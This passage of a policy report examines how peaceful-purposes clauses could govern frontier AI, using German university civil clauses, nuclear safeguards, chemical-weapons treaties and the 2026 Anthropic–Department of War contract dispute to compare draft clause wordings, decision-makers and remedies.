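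German law makes civil clauses difficult to enforce because freedom of research belongs to the individual scientist. At a March 2025 hearing in the parliament of Hesse, one speaker said such clauses are either too soft to achieve anything or unconstitutional (Hessischer Landtag, 2025).

That may be too dismissive. The CDU-Fraktion Berlin (2025), the CDU's group in Berlin's parliament, argued that such restrictions shut universities, particularly the Technical University of Berlin, out of valuable research partnerships and funding. The group wanted to open universities to defence research, so it had reason to emphasise such losses. But if it is even partly right, some researchers have turned down or lost work because of a civil clause.

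Civil clauses have been losing support recently. *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the University of Kassel's senate voted in November 2026 to change the clause that had committed the university to "exclusively peaceful" aims since 2013. Research for military purposes is now possible there, according to *Studentenprotest an der Uni Kassel* (Dünkler, 2026). *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) reports that in Bremen, the CDU, the liberal FDP and the Green politician who initiated the civil clause's inclusion in state law all want to abolish it.

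### Karlsruhe's two halves and Bavaria's ban

From 1956, the statutes of the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre limited it to peaceful purposes. The centre later merged with the University of Karlsruhe, which had no civil clause, to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). *Bestehende Zivilklauseln* (2018), a list by the campaign group Hochschulen für den Frieden, notes that the restriction still applied only to the nuclear side. Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz über das Karlsruher Institut für Technologie* (2009) confirms the split. It attaches "peaceful purposes" to the institute's large-scale research task, but the paragraph on its university task does not contain the phrase.

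The division between KIT's two sides became harder to see after Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Zweites Gesetz zur Weiterentwicklung des Karlsruher Instituts für Technologie* (2020), a bill to merge their organisation, scientific staff and finances. The bill kept the peaceful-purposes phrase only for the research task, so the restriction could apply to one of a scientist's projects but not the next, even in the same laboratory.

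KIT asks its researchers to declare whether an outside funder has an arms division, but according to its guidance, the answer will not affect approval of the project. In *A conversation still in motion*, KIT's president, Hesthaven (2026), wrote that the institute would not start building weapons. That is a policy promise, which the law governing KIT does not require on the university side.

A data centre that held some chips under a peaceful-use condition and others without one would have the same weakness. Its managers could assign each workload to whichever account permitted it, so the condition would affect the bookkeeping more than the work being done.

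A Bavarian law in force since August 2024 forbids universities from restricting research to civilian uses, and allows the use of research results for the military purposes of Germany and its NATO allies. It also obliged universities to cooperate with the German armed forces if the state's science ministry, at the forces' request, found this necessary for national security.

In March 2026 Bavaria's constitutional court struck down that obligation because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence. It dismissed the challenge to the ban on civil clauses as inadmissible (*Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*). It held that the ban protects individual researchers' freedom, and that only a body with the right of academic self-government could complain of losing that right. No university or faculty had joined the case, according to the court's press release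 (*Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*). Bavaria's government told the court that the law bars only a total ban on military research, so a university may still prioritise civilian research.

A joint AI laboratory would need more protection than a Bavarian university had. If its peaceful-purposes clause were only in its own statutes, the host state's parliament could override it with an ordinary law. A treaty provision that needs every member's consent to change, as at CERN, would be much safer.

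### Four things the clause could be tied to

An AI agreement could attach a condition to exported chips, shared computing, a jointly built model or help with safety. The supplier's power over the recipient differs a good deal between them:

| What the state receives | Who controls access | What the supplier can withhold after a breach | Whether control survives copying of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
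| Exported chips | The recipient, once they arrive | Spare parts, software support and later shipments | Only as a legal duty, since the copy runs on other chips |
| Shared computing | Whoever runs the data centre | Access, immediately | No, for any model the user can download |
| A joint laboratory's model | The laboratory, while it alone holds the weights | Access, and all later versions | No for that version; yes for later ones |
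| Safety assistance | Nobody, once the recipient has learned the method | Further help | Copying changes little, since the method has already spread |

Exported chips are the closest match to a supplied reactor. A supplier could demand them back, as the IAEA can with equipment, but a government that had already broken its promise might refuse. Withholding later shipments would give the supplier more leverage, because chips age and a state that wants to stay near the frontier will soon need new ones. Following the nuclear rule, the clause should name both the chips and the models trained on them. Otherwise a state could train a model on the supplied chips as a civilian project, copy the weights to an army data centre and truthfully report that its military had not used the chips.

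With shared computing, the supplier keeps the machines and users send in their workloads from abroad. The operator can close an account the same day it learns of a breach, which is a much stronger remedy than a right to ask for equipment back. But this remedy depends on a rule restricting downloads, because a user who can take away the weights of a model trained there can run it elsewhere after the account is closed. The operator could let users run their models only on site, but that would make the service less attractive to anyone worried about being cut off.

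A joint laboratory could keep the model's weights and answer members' requests without handing them over. Members would have to trust the laboratory with their questions. Defence ministries would be unlikely to do so, but the clause is meant to exclude them anyway. If one member obtained a copy of the model, the others could deny it later versions, which would matter more the faster the old model became outdated. A provision on weights would also not cover the knowledge that scientists took home with them.

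Safety assistance is the hardest of the four to control. It might include methods for protecting weights from theft, testing a model for dangerous behaviour, or training it to follow instructions reliably. The wording could follow that used for nuclear aid. In one technical assistance agreement with the IAEA, the recipient government promised to use the help only for peaceful applications and not for "the furtherance of any military purpose". Another IAEA paper discussed whether safeguards should apply to a state's material and equipment in sensitive fields that benefited from such help. The help was mainly equipment and experts' services.

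There is a reason to exempt safety and security help from an AI clause. An unreliable model in a missile unit, or one whose weights are easy to steal, endangers other countries too. A supplier might therefore reasonably want its rivals' armed forces to have the best methods for preventing accidents and theft. A strict clause would keep such methods from military models, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army. A threat to withhold further safety help after a breach would also be unconvincing, since carrying it out could hurt the supplier.

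### How a state could keep the clause and expand military work

Even if everyone obeys a tied clause, supplied civilian capacity can help an army by freeing the state's own capacity for military work. The report calls this substitution.

A state has 100 units of computing. It uses 60 for civilian work and 40 for military work. A supplier then provides 30 more units for peaceful use only. The state moves 30 units of its existing civilian work onto the supplied chips, and its armed forces take over the capacity this frees:

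| | Civilian work on own chips | Military work on own chips | Civilian work on supplied chips | Total civilian | Total military |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| After | 30 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

The state has kept its promise because its military does not use the supplied chips. Yet its military computing has risen by 75 per cent, from 40 units to 70, while its civilian users have gained nothing. In general, if the state moves *x* units of civilian work onto the supplied chips, military work can rise to 40 + *x*.

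Seventy units is an upper limit. Some civilian work may be hard to move, perhaps because it involves medical records that must stay in a particular building or software written for another type of chip. If only 10 units can move, the military total reaches 50. The armed forces must also have a use for the extra capacity. But the state can get the same result without moving any work. If it was about to buy 30 units for its universities, it can give them the supplied chips and spend the money on 30 units for the army.

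Substitution matters only if the clause excludes military use. If "peaceful" means only "non-aggressive", the state could give the supplied chips directly to its air force.

INFCIRC/66 uses the word "substitution" only for placing an equivalent amount of similar material under safeguards so that the original can leave them. Its rules cover supplied items and their products, but not a state's own uranium that foreign supplies have freed for weapons. A lawyer could argue that the Statute's condition is wider, because aid that frees uranium for a bomb is used "in such a way as to further" a military purpose. Anyone drafting an AI clause who wants this wider coverage should state it explicitly, because the nuclear rules put only the narrower idea into practice.

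### Remedies and their cost

Any remedy has to place some condition on the chips the recipient already owned. With the same invented figures, and all 130 units in use, four possible conditions would lead to these results:

| Condition on the recipient | Civilian work | Most military work allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, beyond peaceful use of the supplied chips | 60 | 70 |
| Civilian work must stay at 60 per cent of the total | 78 | 52 |
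| Civilian work on the state's own chips must not fall below 60 units | 90 | 40 |
| Military work must not exceed 40 units | 90 | 40 |
| No military work at all | 130 | 0 |

The floor on civilian work and the cap on military work have the same effect at first, but not once the state adds computing. If it buys 20 more units with its own money, it can give them all to the army under the floor but not under the cap. The floor is also easier to accept, because the state has to show outsiders only its civilian computing. However, it gives the state a reason to understate that computing before the agreement starts. A government that had 60 civilian units but declared only 40 could later move 20 to military work without breaking the rule.

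A cap would require the state to reveal how much computing its armed forces use, which would be useful intelligence for an enemy, and to hold that figure steady while rivals outside the agreement expanded. Banning all military work would close the gap completely. Most states without nuclear weapons have accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, so conditions on a whole programme are possible. But those states were mostly promising not to acquire weapons they didn't have. The state in the example would give up 40 units of military computing it already has to gain 30 units of civilian computing, and few defence ministries would consider that a good trade.

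The supplier could instead pay only for new projects, such as a disease forecasting service that the recipient had never planned to fund. This requires very little of the recipient and leaves fewer existing workloads to move. But nobody can be sure what a government would have paid for anyway.

How much a supplier can demand depends on whether the recipient can buy elsewhere and how much computing it already has. If another country sells similar chips without conditions, a strict clause will mainly send customers there, so suppliers would need to agree on common terms. A state that already has 10 units, 6 civilian and 4 military, could free only 6 for military use by accepting the same 30 units. It would also have more to lose if deliveries stopped, so it might accept a floor or even a cap. The states with the largest military AI programmes could free the most capacity, but they need outside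 supply least and would have the least reason to accept conditions on the rest of their computing.

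## Writing the prohibition and naming who decides

The drafters of a peaceful-purposes clause have to specify what it forbids, whether it covers one shipment of chips or a whole national programme. Existing treaties use four kinds of wording. Some reserve a thing for "peaceful purposes" without defining the phrase. Some forbid any "military purpose" and define it. Some permit certain purposes and check that a state's holdings fit them. Others forbid a short list of named acts. Vague wording leaves most of the decision to whoever applies the clause, so drafters have to choose the wording and the decision-maker together.

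### "Peaceful purposes" with no definition

The 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, a fairly recent example, provides for a station "for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law" (text in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act*, 1999). Article 3 of the agreement defines "Partner" and "Partner State" but not "peaceful". Japan, which then read the word as non-military in its own space law, and the United States, which read it as non-aggressive, could both sign because neither had to give up its reading.

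> *Clause A (illustrative, author's own wording).* Each Party shall use frontier AI models exclusively for peaceful purposes.

### "Military purpose", direct and indirect

Australia exports uranium on condition that buyers keep it out of military use. Its treaty with China, *Agreement … on the Transfer of Nuclear Material* (Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2006), defines "military purpose" as "direct military applications of nuclear energy or nuclear material", such as weapons and military reactors. The definition excludes indirect uses, such as "power for a military base drawn from a civil power network" and radioisotopes for diagnosis in a military hospital. The treaty defines "peaceful purposes" as every use that is not a military purpose, so an interpreter never has to work out what "peaceful" means on its own.

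An annex settles some doubtful cases by name. Neither country may use the material to propel warships, to make tritium for military purposes, or in munitions. The entry on munitions is useful because a depleted uranium shell relies on the metal's density, so someone might otherwise have argued that it is not a nuclear application.

Australia's later treaty with Britain, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement … on Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018), leaves more room for argument than Australia's treaty with China. The British treaty's list of military purposes is open-ended, and it also forbids using the material "in any way to further any military purpose". A civilian reactor that powers a naval base helps the navy in some way, so it could arguably breach that ban, although the treaty expressly exempts civil grids and a specific rule usually prevails over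 a general one.

> *Clause B (illustrative, author's own wording).* (1) No Party shall use a frontier AI model for any military purpose. (2) "Military purpose" means use in planning or carrying out military operations, or in designing or producing weapons. It does not include indirect uses, such as use in a public service that a military base shares with civilian customers.

A model is only partly comparable to a power grid, because its output depends on the request. A power station sends the same current to a base and to the houses nearby, and has no influence on what either does with it. If a staff officer asks a model for a plan to move 400 vehicles to a port of embarkation, the plan is military even though a commercial service produced it. But because the developer sells the same model to a base and to a haulage company, a government could call the model a shared public service and every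 use of it indirect. Clause B should therefore add that a use is direct or indirect according to what the user does with the output, not where the model runs or who else buys it.

### Permitted purposes, and quantities that fit them

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had to deal with substances that both factories and armies use. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now an ingredient in plastics. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are:

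- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on a chemical's poisonous effect, such as burning it as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control.

An inspector checks whether the claimed purpose is on this list, and then whether the stock fits that purpose. If a plastics plant uses 10 tonnes of phosgene a week, a stock of 20 tonnes fits because it is two weeks' supply. The same stock would not fit at a plant that makes no plastics, regardless of the manager's explanation. For the most dangerous chemicals, the convention instead limits each state to a total of one tonne for permitted purposes.

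A test of this kind can also cover things its drafters did not list. In 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent that was not added to the convention's schedules of chemicals until 2020. The agent was still a chemical weapon because no permitted purpose could explain its use.

> *Clause C (illustrative, author's own wording).* (1) A Party may use a frontier AI model only for (a) civilian purposes; (b) finding and repairing faults in its own networks; or (c) military administration, supply and medical care. (2) The model's access to data and equipment, and the computing assigned to it, must be consistent with that purpose.

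Paragraph 2 cannot simply copy "types and quantities", because a general-purpose model is a type consistent with almost any purpose. Clause C is therefore based on what the model can access. For example, a payroll system doesn't need live video from drones. Quantity also helps, but only to reveal misuse on a large scale. If 200 supply planners each send 50 requests a day, their base should generate about 10,000 a day, and two million would need explaining. But while an attack with phosgene takes a large amount of it, a missile engineer might get the crucial help in a few dozen requests, which nobody would notice among 10,000.

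### A closed list of forbidden functions

A 1995 protocol forbids states to employ one narrow kind of weapon, lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to blind people permanently. Because of the words "one of", a state cannot excuse such a laser by pointing to its other functions. A clause on general-purpose models would need to rule out the same excuse.

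Past arms control gives some support for keeping the list of prohibited uses short. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by the Washington research organisation CNAS, reviewed earlier attempts and found that lasting agreements draw clear and simple lines, while ambiguous ones risk letting the restricted weapon come into widespread use. It concluded that a ban on all military AI was likely infeasible. It also attributed the success of the ban on blinding lasers partly to its narrow scope, which still allows armies to use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

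CNAS acknowledges that most successful bans concern weapons that were not particularly effective, so narrow bans may last because states give up little by keeping them. If that is the reason, a list of prohibited uses that included something armies value highly, such as help with targeting, might fail however clear its wording.

> *Clause D (illustrative, author's own wording).* No Party shall use a frontier AI model, whether as its only function or as one of several, to (a) launch a nuclear weapon or authorise its launch; (b) select and attack a target without a human decision; (c) damage infrastructure on which civilians depend; or (d) design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

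### How nuclear safeguards narrowed the question

Nuclear safeguards moved from a broad ban on military use towards a very short list of prohibited items. The IAEA's older rules were meant to keep its assistance from furthering "any military purpose". Under the narrower 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them or other nuclear explosives, but they do not promise to keep all nuclear technology from their armed forces.

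Comprehensive safeguards follow that treaty. Their template is INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. It covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, rather than a single supplied reactor, but for the "exclusive purpose" of checking that none of the material goes into nuclear weapons or other explosive devices. An inspector can therefore measure the material and compare it with the state's records, without asking whether a reactor's electricity reaches a tank factory. States might have resisted such wide coverage if the prohibition had been just as broad.

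Paragraph 14 of the template deals with military uses that the treaty does not forbid, of which naval propulsion is the main example. Its heading calls them "non-peaceful activities", and it permits them through a procedure:

1. The state tells the agency about the activity. It must make clear that the use does not conflict with any promise to use that particular material peacefully, and that the material will not go into a nuclear explosive.
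2. The two sides agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
4. The agency's agreement covers timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

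Under paragraph 14, nobody has to decide whether a submarine is peaceful. The first step also protects stricter promises made in other agreements. A country that had bought uranium under a treaty like Australia's with China could not use paragraph 14 to fuel a submarine with that uranium, because the treaty forbids using it for naval propulsion.

An AI agreement could adopt the notice and the reports, but returning a model to safeguards would achieve little because the ministry could keep a copy.

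### The arrangement for Australia's submarines

Australia would be the first country to complete an arrangement under this provision for a submarine programme. It plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered ones, as the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026) sets out. Britain and the United States are helping it under the AUKUS partnership. In November 2025, the embassy said that the talks with the agency covered how to divide the sites into areas for nuclear accounting and how to design new buildings to allow inspections.

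Australia and the agency's staff had not agreed on the arrangement by 10 September 2026. That day Britain, speaking for all three AUKUS countries, told the agency's Board of Governors that the arrangement would come to it "for appropriate action" once the two had agreed (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). The Board discussed the programme again on 18 November, with separate agenda items on Brazil and South Korea, according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026).

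The phrase "appropriate action" does not settle whether the Board may reject the arrangement or only take note of it. China has repeatedly put the subject on the Board's agenda. The AUKUS governments reply that the agency's Statute lets it negotiate such arrangements directly and confidentially with a member state, and that China's agenda item undermines the Director General's independent technical role. They deny that anyone will bypass the Board. So even an unusually narrow and clear prohibition led to a dispute over who decides on the exception.

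The exception may also last a long time. According to the Australian Submarine Agency's *International agreements*, the submarines that Australia will build itself will have sealed power units that need no refuelling. Their fuel could stay outside ordinary safeguards for the life of the vessel, although the AUKUS governments promise a "robust package" of verification measures. Britain will supply equipment for these submarines even though its 2018 treaty with Australia lists naval propulsion as a military purpose. This is legally consistent because the treaty's definition applies only to items under that treaty, and the submarine equipment comes under a different one.

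More countries now want the same exception. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, counts South Korea as the third state without nuclear weapons to seek nuclear-powered submarines, after Australia and Brazil. InDepthNews warns that the Australian and Brazilian programmes could encourage others, including Japan. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has welcomed South Korea's commitment to its non-proliferation duties (The Korea Herald, *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans*, 2026). An exception for military AI would have many users from the first day, whereas the nuclear exception went unused for decades.

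### The four clauses on the same four cases

Suppose one model plans supplies on a military base, another looks for software flaws at a cyber command, a third proposes targets to an officer who decides whether to strike, and a fourth helps an engineer design a conventional missile.

| Use | Clause A: "peaceful purposes" | Clause B: no "military purpose" | Clause C: permitted purposes | Clause D: closed list |
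| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply planner | Depends on the reading of "peaceful" | Forbidden for operations; unclear for daily upkeep | Allowed, if its data and computing fit supply work | Allowed |
| Flaw finder | Depends on the reading | Forbidden if it serves an operation; unclear for routine repairs | Allowed for repairs to own networks; otherwise forbidden | Allowed, unless it damages civilian infrastructure |
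| Target nominator | Depends on the reading | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, because an officer decides |
| Missile design | Depends on the reading | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

Clause A gives the same unhelpful answer four times, because it does not choose between the two readings of "peaceful".

Clause B is hard to apply to the supply planner. Moving ammunition to the front is part of an operation. Ordering food for a barracks is further removed, but an army cannot operate without food, and the clause does not say where the prohibition starts. Clause C allows both, but a critic could still check whether the system receives the live positions of enemy units, which would be hard to explain for a supply system. Many people will think clause D is too narrow because it would let the planner supply an invasion, although other law would still forbid the invasion itself.

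Clause C's weak point in the case of the flaw finder is its reference to a party's "own networks". A cyber command uses many of the same commercial programs as its adversaries, so a search for holes in its own systems also turns up ways into theirs. One remedy would be to make the unit report every flaw to the software's maker within, say, 90 days, and to treat unreported flaws as a stockpile. Inspectors would then assess a quantity instead of the unit's intentions, as they do with phosgene. Few cyber commands would like this rule, and inspectors would need to know how many flaws the unit had found. Clause D does not apply until the unit causes damage.

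Clause D's list omits targeting, so the Pentagon's Maven system would comply as long as an officer ordered each strike. A drafter could cover Maven by adding "(e) nominate a person or object for attack". But a ministry might rename its nominations "objects of interest", so the entry would have to define nomination by how officers use the output. Clauses B and C are too broad. Both would forbid a model that marks hospitals and schools so that pilots avoid them, because that is also part of planning an operation. The drafter of either would probably want to exempt the protection of civilians.

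Clause C permits repairs to a party's own networks. If it instead permitted "protection against attack", a government could use a model to design an interceptor, and then almost any other weapon it called defensive. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by limiting "protective purposes" to protection against toxic chemicals, with equipment such as masks and detectors. No wording fully solves the problem of general engineering. A model that improves the motor of a satellite launcher also improves the motor of a missile, and the work may be finished before anyone decides which to build.

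A government that wants to permit AI for military payroll but forbid it for targeting could use clause C, or clause D with the extra entry. Clause C would restrain more because it forbids any use not on its list, and armed forces would strongly contest it for the same reason. Without the extra entry, clause D seems the easiest to sign because it leaves most current military uses unrestricted.

### Who decides whether a use is allowed

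Under a self-judging clause, each party decides for itself. The best-known example, the security exception in the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in situations that include war and other emergencies in international relations. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could check whether such an emergency existed and whether the government was acting in good faith. The United States maintains that no panel may review a government's decision.

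Precise wording partly makes up for the lack of an outside judge. A government that judges its own compliance with clause A can sincerely call nearly anything peaceful. Under clause D, the same government could not plausibly claim to have complied if a model had launched a nuclear weapon.

Under Article 9 of the space station agreement, the partner that provides an element of the station, such as a laboratory module, "shall determine whether a contemplated use of that element is for peaceful purposes". If an American agency wanted to run a military experiment in Japan's module, Japan would decide whether that use was peaceful. Japan would also decide about its own experiments there, so the rule is self-judging only for the owner. The word "contemplated" is also somewhat useful, because the question comes up before the work starts.

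Suppose Japan contributed a data centre to a joint AI project, and Canada contributed a model. An American navy laboratory that wanted to use both for sonar research would need each owner to accept the use as peaceful. Under an exception in the Government of Canada's text, however, a partner may not use this rule to keep others from "resources derived from the Space Station infrastructure", such as electrical power. Drafters should think carefully before copying the exception, because chips and data centres are the obvious infrastructure of an AI project, and it could take the decision away from the partner with the most practical control. The rule also stops working once a user has its own copy of the model, and it does not cover programmes that states run alone.

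An independent panel would treat all parties alike, and is the only one of the three that could judge a large power's own programme. But to decide whether a model nominates targets, the panel might need to see what officers ask it, and few armed forces would agree to that. The approach in paragraph 14 partly solves this problem. The state would declare a function, and the panel would examine which data and equipment the model can reach, without reading individual requests. This would suit clause C, but would be less useful for clause B, where the answer depends on what people do with the output.

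It also matters who sits on the panel. The nuclear agency has a technical staff and a Board of governments, and the AUKUS dispute is partly about which should handle the matter. Governments may distrust experts as well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses a council of experts that would approve looser limits on training, and notes that states could disagree with the council about which risks matter and how cautious to be, and might see it as a limit on their sovereignty. Governments would have less to fear from a panel that only applied a written list to declared facts.

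### Reservations and withdrawal

A state can weaken a clause when it joins a treaty by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this unless the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation defeats the treaty's object and purpose. Many states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but reserved the right to use them against an enemy that used them first, so the ban only kept those states from using them first. Governments might well attach the same condition to a ban on AI targeting.

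Under clause A, a state would not need a reservation. It could declare that it understands "peaceful" to allow self-defence, and because the treaty does not define the word, other parties could not easily show that the declaration changed the clause's meaning.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles. But the American law that implements it reintroduces a self-judging exception by letting the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security interests. A drafter should forbid reservations and require each party to publish the domestic law that implements the clause.

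Rules on leaving vary widely:

| Agreement | When a party may leave | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia–China, 2006 | After 30 years | 180 days |
| Australia–UK, 2018 | After 30 years | 12 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | If extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal for limits on AI training | In extraordinary circumstances | 4 months |

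If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only where the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Omitting the clause would make leaving harder, but it might also keep cautious governments from joining.

Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. The remaining parties would therefore have time to respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. His reasoning suits a cap on training but not a limit on use, because an air force that already has a model and chips could switch them from maintenance to targeting within days. A peaceful-purposes clause needs a notice period long enough for other governments to negotiate and prepare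 their own forces, which suggests something closer to the 12 months in the British treaty. However, a state that fears for its security may ignore a long notice period.

Like the IAEA's project agreements, both Australian treaties keep a party that leaves bound by its duties over material it has already received.

### Adding functions later

A closed list goes out of date as models acquire abilities that nobody foresaw. Reopening the treaty to update it would be slow and would give governments a chance to weaken the existing entries, so it would be better to put the list in an annex with its own amendment procedure.

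The two Australian treaties use different procedures for a similar problem, keeping up with changes to the IAEA's definitions of nuclear material. Under the treaty with China, a change takes effect only when both parties have accepted it in writing. Under the treaty with Britain, it takes effect unless one of them objects. In an agreement with 50 parties, the first method would let one slow ministry hold up a new entry without explaining why. Under the second, a government that wanted to keep a function off the list would have to object openly. The change might still not bind a government that objected, and the large military powers would be the most likely to object.

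Clause C needs fewer updates, because a new military function stays forbidden until the parties permit it, but it can still become unclear what its permitted purposes cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits chemicals for law enforcement, and in 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow with an incapacitating gas that killed more than a hundred hostages. The convention's parties did not decide until 2021 that spraying such drugs into the air is inconsistent with law enforcement. An AI agreement would need a standing body that could make such rulings within months.

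Regular review also has a drawback. Finke notes that developers who expect limits to lapse on a fixed date can use the time before then to prepare. Ministries could do the same before an entry comes up for review. An entry should therefore remain in force until the parties agree to remove it.

### What follows a finding of breach

In both Australian treaties, the supplier can act on its own finding of a breach. If China broke its promises, Australia could suspend deliveries and demand corrective steps. If China did not take those steps within a reasonable time, Australia could demand the material back. The British treaty has the same remedies but requires the two governments to consult before either uses them. Consultation protects a state against a hasty accusation, but it also gives a guilty state time to hide what it did.

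If a clause covered whole national programmes, no supplier could cut off a state that broke it, so the parties would have to create penalties. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a state's rights, and in 2021 they took away Syria's vote after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. An AI agreement could also withdraw the benefits of membership, if it offered benefits that states wanted to keep.

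It also matters whether a finding takes effect automatically. If the parties had to accept it by consensus, the accused state could block it. The World Trade Organization reversed this rule for its panels, whose reports stand unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. Governments with large armed forces may refuse to let findings take effect automatically, but they might accept it for a mild first step, such as an order to stop the use and preserve the records.

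Deciding quickly may be the hardest part. The treaty with China gives the parties 12 months to negotiate before they turn to arbitration. Its time limits for choosing arbitrators, exchanging written arguments, holding a hearing and giving a decision then add up to about 285 days, so a ruling could take roughly 21 months. Uranium will still be there by then, but a frontier model will probably have several successors, and the war in which someone misused it may be over. An AI clause would need to include a power to order a pause within days, on incomplete evidence, with a full decision to follow.

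## Carrying the clause into licences and government contracts

Treaties bind states, but private companies build most frontier models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could not sign a peaceful-purposes clause, and an officer who sends a request to one of their models would probably never read it. A government that accepted the clause would have to turn it into domestic law, and someone would then have to write it into the licences and contracts under which armed forces obtain models. In 2026 the US Department of War and Anthropic went to court over similar contract terms, and the record shows in unusual detail how such terms can fail.

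### From the treaty to the model

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is a precedent for the first step. It makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires governments to authorise and continually supervise those companies. Without such a rule, a state is not usually responsible for what a company does on its own account, so a government could keep its promise to use AI peacefully while a developer on its territory sold targeting software to another country's army.

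Suppose a treaty forbids its parties to let a frontier model select and attack a target without a human decision. That rule has to pass through four stages:

| Stage | Who has to act | What the rule becomes | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | Governments | A promise to other states | A major power stays out or withdraws |
| Domestic law | The legislature | A statute that binds companies and the armed forces | The statute exempts the defence ministry |
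| Licence or contract | The developer, any reseller and the buyer | A use restriction, meaning a term that forbids certain uses | The buyer refuses the term, or a reseller leaves it out |
| Model | The developer | Training or filters that make the model refuse | The model cannot tell what its answer is for |

American courts will not enforce many treaties until Congress passes a statute to implement them, and judges then decide how far the statute reaches. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car and door handle. The Court doubted that Congress had meant to include such an ordinary crime. The result was probably sensible, but a court could narrow an AI statute in the same way.

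The contract stage often involves several companies, because armed forces buy many models through contractors. A workable term would have to follow the model from one to the next:

> *Contract term (illustrative, author's own wording).* The Customer shall not use the Model for any function listed in the Annex to the Treaty, and shall include this term in every contract under which another person uses the Model on the Customer's behalf.

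Technical limits work best when a request's purpose is clear from the request itself. Anthropic has blocked its model Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to a federal appeals court ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). A ban on autonomous attack is much harder to build in, because a model that labels vehicles in a video may have no information about whether an officer or a weapon will receive the labels. When a judge asked at the hearing in May why Anthropic could not build its own ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" into the model, the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that this was not currently possible, Courthouse News reported. A ban on that use therefore has to rely almost entirely on the written term.

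### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

The most detailed account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

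Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Because they prohibited only a short, closed list of functions, the terms were far from the non-military reading of "peaceful".

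Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. The company could not see the department's requests, and it could not alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for requests, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the software that produced them could not intervene.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that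 AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts. This wording only commits the department to obeying the law, and there was little law on the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. The main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote itself and can change as long as it tells the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

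### The ultimatum and the designations

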